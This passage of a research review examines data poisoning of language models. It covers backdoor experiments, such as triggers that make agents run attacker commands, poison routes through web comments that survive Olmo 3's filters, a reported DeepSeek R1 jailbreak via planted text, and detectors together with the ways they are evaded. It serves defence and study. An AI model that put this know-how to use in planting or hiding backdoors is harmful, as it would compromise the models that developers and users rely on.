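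The best figure in the table came from strong steering, which also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The result for weak steering is better evidence for the method, because it reduced toxicity to less than half that of the other model with almost no loss in text prediction. For supervised fine-tuning, which developers use far more than steering, the gain was under two points.

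Li and colleagues started from C4, which developers had already filtered heavily. Their result is therefore a better argument for lighter filtering than for adding 4chan data to ordinary web text, which already contains plenty of abuse. The benefit also depends on someone applying steering. When the team attacked the models with optimised prompts, steering cut the attacks' success rate from 82% to 38.5% for the 4chan model and from 80% to 46% for the other. But if the 4chan model were released with open weights, anyone could run it without steering, and it would then be the more toxic of the two.

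O'Brien and colleagues accept that seeing bad behaviour may help a model avoid it, but they think this applies only to propensities. If so, a developer could remove all hazardous biology and keep some abusive text. The choice is harder for social bias, because deleting toxic sentences reduced stereotypes in the BabyLM experiments. Those experiments measured stereotypes without any later correction, whereas Li and colleagues measured toxicity after correction, so both results can hold. It is not yet known whether more exposure to stereotypes would also make them easier to correct.

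## What data poisoning is, and how little of it is needed

Data poisoning is when someone deliberately tampers with training data to change how a model behaves, without the developer's consent. Most of the abusive and stereotyped text in a training corpus is there only because people wrote it for other people and a crawler collected it.

Developers also change training data on purpose, so a change counts as poisoning only if the developer didn't consent to it. O'Brien and colleagues were curating data when they mixed false biology papers into the training data of their own models. A stranger who got the same papers into Common Crawl, hoping to mislead any models trained on it, would be poisoning the data.

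### Poison, bias and error

Bias can arise unintentionally, and so can noise, which means errors that serve no purpose, such as a clerk's typing mistakes. Accidental contamination is material that gets into the data by mistake and affects the model or its results, such as questions from a test that the developer later uses to measure the model.

The hiring example shows that deliberate changes to the data can shift a model's score more than the same number of random errors. Managers hired 20 of the 100 applicants whose CVs mentioned a women's club or college, so the model scored such applicants at 0.2. Suppose typing mistakes reverse the outcome in ten of the 200 records. On average, five of the mistakes would fall in this group, turning one hire into a rejection and four rejections into hires, and the score would rise to 0.23. Someone who wanted to lower the score and could choose the ten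 records would instead turn ten of the group's 20 hires into rejections, and the score would fall to 0.1.

A person reading an altered record could not tell whether it was a mistake or part of an attack, because the text would look the same either way.

### What an attacker might want

NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning in a 2023 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. For language models, a useful fourth category is attempts to shift an opinion.

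Availability poisoning makes a model worse overall. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures the damage as the percentage increase in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. If a clean model has a perplexity of 20 on ordinary text and a poisoned one has 22, the damage is 10%. In the experiments, damage followed an approximate power law in the poisoned share of the data, so doubling that share multiplied the damage by roughly the same factor whatever the starting share. In *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on protecting AI systems used by the US government, Banerjee and Aarne consider such sabotage relatively easy to detect because it shows up in ordinary performance tests.

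Targeted poisoning changes a model's answer to a particular question. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a false claim that raw pork is safe to eat. An attack on opinion makes the model favour one side of a question that may have no single right answer, such as which of two car makers is better. Backdoor poisoning plants hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Banerjee and Aarne also warn of secret loyalties, in which a future model would work for the attacker in many situations without a trigger.

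### Hard cases

The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), it produces no original content and republishes material from Russian state media and similar sources. The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Publishing millions of articles for so few readers makes little sense unless they are meant for machines, and DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) concludes that the network is almost certainly intended to shape what language models say. (DFRLab is a research group at the Atlantic Council that studies influence operations.)

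That would make the network a poisoning attempt only if it targets training data. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, said it targets chatbots' "retrieved data", the pages a chatbot looks up while answering. Misleading pages retrieved this way do not change the model's weights, and the developer can keep them out by blocking the site.

State media are harder to classify. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies showing that government control of the media already affects models through their training data. In one experiment, as *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) summarises it, further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. But governments controlled the press long before language models existed, mainly to influence people. An article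 written for that purpose introduces bias, while the same article would be poison if an editor published it to influence models.

A developer may not need to know whether biased text was written to skew a model before filtering it out. The team behind *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a multilingual model, filters state propaganda out of its Russian data. The team notes that Russian text on some subjects mostly gives the official view because the law suppresses the alternatives, so it would skew the model whatever the writers intended.

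A company is also poisoning data if it publishes hundreds of flattering comparisons so that models will recommend its products, even if every comparison is true, but publishing them for customers is advertising. DFRLab found that Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, could complete the phone numbers and web addresses in some companies' paid press releases, but nothing suggests that those companies were thinking of language models.

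Some artists use software such as Nightshade to make slight changes to their own pictures, so that an image generator trained on copies learns the wrong associations. This fits the definition of poisoning, since the change is deliberate, made without the developer's consent, and meant to affect the model, but it isn't necessarily wrong. The developer may have taken the pictures without asking, in which case the artist may have the better moral claim.

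### How good is the evidence of real attacks?

DFRLab found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. This is strong evidence that the material reaches a source many developers use. But each monthly crawl collects about two billion pages, and developers filter them before training. DFRLab expects the pages to skew future models but could not test this because the model it examined had a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

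The group did test older material by giving the largest version of Llama 3.1 the opening sentence of an article and checking whether the model reproduced the rest. It reproduced almost all of an article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model reproduced nothing from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites.

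The RT result shows that the text was very probably in the training data, but not that the model would repeat the claim to someone who asks about Ukraine. RT also writes for human readers.

Tests of chatbots have produced conflicting results. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids*, an article in Harvard's Misinformation Review, objects that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions and did not separate answers that endorsed a claim from answers that called it disinformation. Its own test asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site, almost always in response to questions about obscure claims.

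The researchers blame data voids, subjects on which good sources are scarce, and find little evidence of manipulation. But the two explanations are compatible, since someone who wants to influence chatbots would do well to write about subjects that nobody else covers. Neither test can show that training data was poisoned, because these chatbots could search the web. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) has the same problem, since a citation shows what a chatbot retrieved, not what it was trained on.

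The clearest claim of a successful attack concerns DeepSeek R1. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, and that after the model trained on this text, users could bypass its safety training. Their source is an account Pliny co-wrote. Without DeepSeek's training data, outsiders can't check whether the data included the text or whether the text caused the behaviour.

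There is good evidence that people publish enough propaganda for it to end up in web archives, and some evidence that models memorise parts of it. Evidence that a deliberate attack has changed a widely used model is much weaker. Controlled experiments give a better idea of what an attack could do.

### Why small groups are cheap targets

An attacker who wants a model to treat a group unfairly needs less poison if the group is small. Suppose 500 of a dataset's 10,000 records come from a minority, and an attacker controls another 100. If the attacker labels all 100 as minority records, the poison is only 1% of the data but equals a fifth of the minority's genuine records.

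A developer's efforts to be fair can then backfire. Suppose a classifier accepts 30% of applicants from each group, and the attacker's 100 records replace others at random, leaving about 495 genuine minority records. If the planted records all describe outstanding minority applicants, the classifier accepts all of them and seems to accept 42% of the minority. A developer who measures acceptance rates on these data and wants them to be equal will raise the threshold for the minority until its measured rate drops to 30%. At that threshold, the classifier accepts only 16% of the genuine minority applicants.

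Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, give a limit on how far an attacker can shift a group's apparent acceptance rate. If α is the corrupted share of the data and *r* is the group's share, then

shift ≤ α / ((1 − α)*r* + α).

If 1% of the data is corrupted, the limit is about 17 percentage points for a group that supplies 5% of the records and about 2 points for a group that supplies half.

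A more careful learning method cannot always avoid the damage. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, studied an attacker who knows the learning method and the true distribution of the data, and can replace a random share α of the records with anything. One of their measures of unfairness is the gap between two groups' acceptance rates. They proved that, for any learning method, there is a problem on which the attacker has at least an even chance of making the gap wider than necessary by

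min{α/(2*P*₀), 1},

where *P*₀ is the smaller group's share. With 1% corruption and a 5% group, that is 10 percentage points. For two groups of equal size it is 1 point. The resulting classifier is as accurate as any of those available, so a test of accuracy would not reveal the harm.

The proof uses two hypothetical worlds in which different classifiers are fair. The attacker plants records that make the data from the two worlds indistinguishable. A method that relies only on the data must behave the same way in both worlds, so it fails in at least one. Collecting more data does not help, because the attacker corrupts the same share of it.

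This is a worst case. The proof relies on a specially built problem with only two classifiers to choose from, and a classifier that accepted everyone would have no gap. Konstantinov and Lampert found methods that, with enough data, keep the damage within a constant factor of the limit. Blum and colleagues showed that allowing some random decisions can reduce the loss of accuracy. If the fairness rule is equal acceptance rates, that loss is at most proportional to α. But they require the rates to be equal only in the corrupted data, so there could still be a gap among real applicants.

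### Two hundred and fifty documents

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors in language models by poisoning 0.1% of their pretraining data. For Olmo 3, that share would be nearly six billion tokens. If attackers needed a fixed share, larger training sets would make models harder to poison, because attackers would have to plant more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

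The models learned from the poisoned data to write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, when a model does not yet follow instructions. They compared the perplexity of the text the models wrote with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest.

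The result is less surprising given how little clean data can teach a model about a trigger. Suppose a million documents mention engineers and 25% of them use "she". Adding 250 more documents with "she" would raise the share to only 25.02%. But if those 250 documents contain a phrase that appears nowhere else, they are the model's only evidence about what follows it, however large the rest of the corpus is. More clean text can still dilute the effect during training, but Souly and colleagues note that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may compensate.

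The same pattern appeared when the team taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack worked about equally well once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

The researchers also tried a more harmful behaviour, but only in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and for Llama this held even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. However, an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which developers usually choose themselves.

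The study does not show that 250 web pages could make a finished chatbot dangerous. The researchers did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, and they say more complex behaviours may need more poisoned data. Their models also trained on much less text for their size than current models such as the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, which trained on nearly 850 tokens per weight.

### Tests of a worse behaviour

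A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful behaviour through every stage of training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command giving an attacker control of the computer.

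A backdoor planted by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data survived post-training. An attack counted as successful if the agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. The success rate against the largest model was 92.7% when the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain, and 10.5% when it was a rare string in other material the agent read. The average rate for a single attempt could be as low as about 8% and 0.4% respectively, but an attacker may get many attempts. Models trained without poisoned data never produced the command.

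The backdoor was also stronger in larger models. With the ordinary trigger, success rose from 13.1% in the smallest to 51.9% and then 92.7%.

These results required far more than 250 documents, since a rate of 0.1% corresponds to about half a million of the short documents in this study. The team also tried 2,500 documents, totalling about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish. With the rare trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 1.4%. That was a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave only 0.8%, so the exact figures mean little. The results still suggest that instilling a complex behaviour that has to survive post-training takes much more poison than producing gibberish measured straight after pretraining.

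Adding clean data does not always reduce the effect of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. The classifier then classified 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7. When the team added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%.

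Without the clean images, the classifier could predict the labels from the shapes of the digits and make little use of the patch. The clean images included the same shapes without a patch, and these were not labeled as 7s, so the patch became the best predictor of that label. Clarke and colleagues found similar effects when fine-tuning language models, although they still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. A developer therefore can't judge how dangerous a dataset is from its poisoned share alone.

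### Would poison survive curation?

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data. An attacker on the web has to get text onto pages that a crawler will visit, and that text has to survive the developer's filters. Earlier work focused on well-known sources. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, enough to poison about 0.27% of Dolma.

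In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated what would happen to text posted in the comments under ordinary web pages. They posted nothing on live sites. Instead, they replaced existing comments in archived copies of pages and ran these through the tools used to build Olmo 3's web data. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances of passing each step:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of a million |
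|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment remains when a program extracts the text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% | 1,340 |

The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13% of pages. The last factor is the share of pages that passed three filters. Simple rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest. Pages with their original comments passed all three only slightly more often, at 7.2%. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a planted comment on a good page usually gets through.

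Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus. But an attacker would reach 0.13% only by commenting on every page that has comments. By the paper's count, only about 23% of those pages accept comments without an account, which would reduce the estimate to about 0.03%. Spam protection would reduce it further. On the other hand, an attacker could choose pages that have comments, and a comment already on such a page has about a 4% chance of reaching the training data.

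Advertisements did not work as a route. The researchers looked at more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty, because the advertisement loads only when someone opens the page in a browser. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, some slots contained text, but none of it came from advertisers.

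Rewriting the data removes some kinds of poison but not others. When a language model rephrased poisoned pages, random characters meant to teach a model to produce gibberish remained in 1.2% of them, and a trigger for harmful answers remained in 6.7%. Claims that one brand was better than another remained in 65.3%, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

### How much is left after post-training

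To find out whether such claims affect a model, Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text that contained a small share of them. The claims favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The team then fine-tuned the models on clean examples and checked how often each one gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50%. These are the results for the largest model:

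| | No poison | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

One poisoned token in 100,000 was enough to shift the pretrained model by 11 points, but fine-tuning removed most of the effect. The remaining shift no longer depended clearly on the amount of poisoned data. With 0.1% poisoned data, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest.

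Hu and colleagues saw the opposite trend, with larger models keeping more of the backdoor. One possible reason is that clean fine-tuning data teaches a model how to answer ordinary questions, including ones about companies, but contains few or no examples of how to respond to a trigger. The two studies also measured different things. Counting a single success in 32 attempts can reveal a tendency too weak to change an average preference much.

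## Searching the training data for poison

Suppose a training corpus has a billion documents and 250 of them are poisoned, the number that reliably taught models to write gibberish in the tests by Souly and colleagues. The developer checks every document with a detector that has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate:

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 248 | 2 | 250 |
| Clean | 9,999,998 | 989,999,752 | 999,999,750 |

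Only about one flagged document in 40,000 is poisoned, so a flag is almost no evidence of an attack. Checking every flagged document for one minute would take one person about 80 years of full-time work. Even a false positive rate of one in a million would give four false alarms for every poisoned document. Reading a random sample is no better, because a person would have to read about 2.8 million documents for an even chance of seeing a poisoned one. Banerjee and Aarne warn that this gets harder as datasets grow.

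But the developer doesn't need to know which flagged documents are poisoned. Discarding all ten million would remove 1% of the corpus and leave two or three poisoned documents, and the gibberish attack already failed with 100. By that standard, 60% recall would be enough against 250 poisoned documents, since it would leave 100. The attacker can plant more, though. Getting 250 past the detector would take 625 documents at 60% recall and 25,000 at 99%.

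Real filters with such high recall usually discard much more than 1%. The filter in *DETER* (2026) had to discard 20% of the text in a corpus to remove 99% of the medical documents, and more than half of the documents it flagged weren't medical. The people who built it also knew what they were looking for. A developer searching for poison has no examples of an attack that nobody has tried yet, so recall on known poison may be a poor guide to recall on a new kind. If recall fell to 10%, the attacker would need only 278 documents to get 250 through.

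The filters that developers already use are a poor substitute. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed web crawlers text and code that looks normal but contains deliberate errors. They found fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public pipeline for cleaning code, compared with 95.0% of real code. They also tested pages from tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated text. Only 16.4% of those pages passed the filters at first, but a trivial change in formatting raised this to 91.9%. Common Crawl already holds 564 documents from three such sources, though the study doesn't show that they have changed any model. Removing duplicates may not help either, since it made no difference to the planted comments that Graf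 and colleagues tracked.

### Why a detector needs an assumption

To recognise unfamiliar poison, a detector has to assume something about how poison differs from ordinary data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that such an assumption is unavoidable. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. A classifier trained on the result was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to another picture. The hat worked as a backdoor trigger even though every altered training image was still a correctly labelled picture of a cat.

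Triggers can also occur without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on the original ImageNet label the picture "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. According to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), the usual assumption is that poisoned examples are outliers.

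### Spectral signatures

One influential way to find outliers comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. A neural network that classifies images first turns each one into a long list of numbers, called its representation. A trigger is a strong clue to the label the attacker chose, so training should make it prominent in the representation even if it is only one pixel of the image. The method has five steps:

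1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, take the representation *R*(*x*) of every example and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction *v* in which the results vary most, known as the top singular vector.
4. Give each example the score ((*R*(*x*) − average) · *v*)².
5. Discard the examples with the highest scores and train again from scratch.

Suppose a share ε of the examples with some label are poisoned, and the average representation of the poisoned examples lies at a distance Δ from that of the clean ones. This gap adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If the ordinary variance within each group is much smaller, *v* lies close to that line, and the poisoned examples get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the two groups almost completely if

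Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. With 5% poison, Δ has to be about 11σ. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, the same formula gives about 4,900σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method could work with a smaller gap. Still, the extra variance shrinks in proportion to ε, and the direction of greatest variation in a web corpus would probably reflect subject or language instead. A pretraining corpus also has no labels to divide it into small groups. For 250 documents to make up 5% of a group, the group could have only 5,000 members.

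The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In one attack, they added 250 poisoned images, and the network misclassified 89.8% of test images that contained the trigger. The method removed all but seven of the poisoned images, and after they retrained the network, the attack never worked. In another test, 57 poisoned images remained, but the attack's success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%.

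The developer has to guess the largest possible number of poisoned examples, and the method then discards one and a half times that number from every label. With a guess of 250, it discards 3,750 images from CIFAR-10, at least 3,500 of which are clean. The method also needs a network already trained on the suspect data, and it fails if clean and poisoned examples have similar representations. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports tests on such a case, with 100 poisoned images among 800. The method flagged 135 images, and in most of the tests none of them was poisoned.

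### Clustering internal activity

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also begin by training a network on the suspect data. They record the activity in its last hidden layer for each example, compress this to ten numbers, and split the examples with each label into two clusters. They assume that a network gives clean and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. In one test, the attacker added a sticker to pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. The network recognised real speed-limit signs by their usual features, and the poisoned pictures by the features of a stop sign plus the sticker.

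The program always produces two clusters, even if there is no poison, so someone has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. The clusters' relative size is one clue. When 15% of the examples with a label were poisoned, the clusters usually held about 85% and 15% of them. Clean examples split more evenly, at worst 70% to 30%. A more reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and have it classify the examples left out. The new network mostly gave clean examples the labels they already had and poisoned examples the labels they should have had.

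The method found nearly all the poison in handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, with almost no false positives, but at least 10% of the examples with the target label were poisoned in each case. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) later measured how clearly the clusters separated, and sets of clean images often scored as high as sets that contained backdoor examples. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the clusters separate poorly if the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel.

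Khaddaj and colleagues compared clustering with their own version of spectral signatures on eight attacks against CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on images with the trigger for four of these attacks. A successful defence would bring this accuracy back to about 87%, the accuracy on ordinary images.

| Labels of poisoned images | Share of data poisoned | No defence | Clustering | Spectral signatures |
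|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% |
| Wrong | 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% |
| Correct | 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% |
| Correct | 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% |

Both methods did little against the two attacks with wrong labels, even though those attacks did the most damage.

Text for a chatbot has no labels, so *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that compares answers instead. The method flags training examples whose answers differ greatly from those of a reference model, then clusters the flagged answers by their distinctive words. Poisoned answers tend to form tight clusters because the attacker wants the same kind of output each time. The method beat earlier detectors on two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset. It needs a trustworthy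 reference model that wasn't trained on the suspect data, and it might miss a backdoor that produces a different harmful answer every time.

### Screening examples before training

A developer can also use a language model to judge each example. This doesn't require a model trained on the suspect data, but it assumes that the judging model can detect harm from the examples themselves.

Judges work well against some attacks. In *Hail to the Thief* (2025), several computers trained a model together by reinforcement learning and shared the answers they generated, and an attacker tampered with some of them. A judge with 14 billion weights checked the answers for malicious content, and answers it rejected earned no reward. This completely stopped two of the three attacks. The third worked until about the fiftieth round of training, after which the honest models unlearned the behaviour.

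Results were much worse in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), which mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary maths examples. The poisoned examples looked like normal training data and contained nothing harmful. The researchers tried a judge and three programs that search for unusual text, in several configurations, and most found no poison.

The best recent results come from comparing examples with one another. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this with captioned images. Its premise is that poisoned examples may look harmless but still have to influence training, so a small number of them must all push the model in the same direction. For instance, if an attacker pairs different pictures with captions that share a phrase, the captions will resemble one another more than the pictures do.

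TraceGuard takes the ten images most similar to a given image and checks whether their captions also match, then does the same starting from the caption. It also counts how often phrases recur and tests whether deleting a phrase makes the caption match those of similar images more closely. It removes examples that rank high on several of these measures. TraceGuard uses an existing model for the comparisons, so nobody has to train on the suspect data first.

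Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data on average. The earlier filter with the highest recall, which uses existing models to check whether an image and its text are consistent, removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. In models trained on data filtered by TraceGuard, 13 of the 19 attacks had a success rate of at most 1%.

Catching most of the poison didn't always stop the attack. TraceGuard caught 91.3% of the poison in one attack, yet the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test of the same attack, removing only the detected poison left the success rate at 79%, while removing all of it lowered the rate to 1.6%. TraceGuard also removed 5–10% of the data from collections with no poison, and 20% when a clean collection came from several sources. In tests of one attack at four poison rates below 5%, TraceGuard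 missed the poison each time. By comparison, 250 documents in a billion is a rate of 0.000025%.

### Tracing an output to its data

Data attribution starts with something bad that a model has produced and looks for the training examples responsible. Ideally, one would remove an example, train again and see how much less likely the output became. Doing this for every example would take far too long, so most methods estimate the effect from gradients. The gradient for an example shows how training on it would shift the model's weights. A simple score for a training example *x* is

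score(*x*) = *g*(output) · *g*(*x*),

where *g* stands for the gradient. The score is high if training on *x* would shift the weights in a direction that also makes the bad output more likely. Influence functions, a more elaborate version, also take into account how sensitive the model is to shifts in different directions.

Attribution assumes that the poison affected the model's bad behaviour more than clean examples did. It needs a model trained on the suspect data, and usually an example of the bad behaviour. A developer who has never seen the trigger has no bad output to trace, so attribution is more useful for investigating a known attack than for discovering one.

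Some methods work very well when they start from a known bad output. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test with 5,000 instructions, 5% of which had a trigger and an answer with altered sentiment. A method that combines gradients with internal representations identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Methods based on gradients alone did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were similar. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) also reports near-perfect results for a new method on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, while methods based on influence did poorly.

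Other recent results are weaker, and they depend on which feature of the output the developer traces. In one set of tests in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), about 11% of examples picked at random were poisoned. When the researchers used gradients to trace the probability of the whole response, 15% of the examples ranked in the top twentieth were poisoned. When they instead traced the chosen answer's lead over the alternatives, the share rose to 34%.

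Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) records the necessary gradients while a model trains, which added 2.6% to the time needed to fine-tune a model with a billion weights and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. But on planted backdoors, attribution by gradients was no better than simpler checks, such as the size of an example's gradient.

Attribution can also work without a known bad output if the developer measures how training examples affect one another. Khaddaj and colleagues did this on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average score on examples with some feature when the training set contains *k* other examples with it. The strength of the feature is then

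*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

the effect of adding one more. A trigger has to be strong for the attack to work, and if some natural feature is stronger, an attacker could simply use that one. To estimate these effects for a single setting, the team trained 100,000 small models, each on a random half of the data. Discarding the highest-scoring examples, usually a tenth of the dataset, restored accuracy on images with the trigger to at least 83% in all eight settings. No developer could afford to do this with a large language model.

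*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) looked for poison in the data used to fine-tune summarisation models. They flagged examples with unusually high influence and checked whether each summary matched its document. Between 85% and 92% of the examples they identified were poisoned, even when the attacks were designed to evade the defence. However, fine-tuning sets are small, and precision would be far lower in a search for a few hundred poisoned documents in a web corpus.

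Attribution has worked less well for behaviour that many training examples contribute to. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) used standard influence functions to find the training text that seemed most responsible for toxic output. Removing up to 10% of the data on this basis and retraining a small model cut toxicity by at most 10%.

### Attackers who know the defence

*SoK* (2025), a review of evaluations of backdoor defences, found that researchers almost never test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. Selected defences performed substantially worse when the review tested them against such attackers and on harder datasets.

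Li and colleagues did test TraceGuard this way. For one attack, altering both the images and the text cut recall to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without any defence from 87% to 8%. This supports their argument that poison can't evade detection without losing influence. The attacker did better in another case, where recall fell to 12.7% and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

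Many other defences have failed against poison designed to evade them. The most extreme case so far is in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), where the poisoned examples show no visible sign of their purpose. None of the 11 defences tested stopped this poison, including a judge that knew exactly how the attack worked, although judges did stop more conventional poison.

### The cost to minorities

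Toxicity filters remove text about some groups more often than others, and searching for outliers can have the same effect. A low overall false positive rate can hide this. Suppose 1% of the billion documents are in a minority dialect, and a detector wrongly flags 30% of those documents and 0.7% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate is about 1%, but discarding everything it flags would remove three million of the dialect's ten million documents.

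Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured the damage done by EPIc, a defence that discards examples whose gradients are unlike those of the others. In one test, a classifier had to sort photographs of faces into blond and not blond, and blond men were the smallest group. EPIc removed nearly all the poison but also most of the blond men.

The researchers compared this with a version of EPIc that could not remove anyone in the smallest group. Accuracy on the worst-served group was 54.8% with that protection and 40.5% without it. Overall accuracy was 93.9% with it and 94.0% without it, so a developer who looked only at the overall figure would have seen no problem. The attack almost never worked in either case, so protecting the group did no harm. However, the researchers could protect it only because they knew who belonged to it and which examples were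 poisoned.

Conversely, methods that help minorities can make poison more effective. Some of these methods work without knowing who belongs to which group. One called Just Train Twice trains a model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and repeats those examples when training a second model. On the photographs, it chose 96.7% of the blond men for repetition, but also 99.9% of the poison. The attack then succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poison out of the repeated examples.

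Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, wrongly labelled poison is very likely to be harder for a model to predict than genuine minority examples. If a method selects examples by how badly the model predicts them, any cut-off that selects the minority examples will then select the poison too. The theorem does not rule out a defence that discards only the very hardest examples. In the experiments, however, EPIc removed poison and the smallest group at similar rates.

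Combining EPIc with methods that help minorities didn't solve the problem. When EPIc was strict enough to stop the attack, it left too few minority examples for those methods to help. When it was more lenient, it left enough poison for those methods to amplify.

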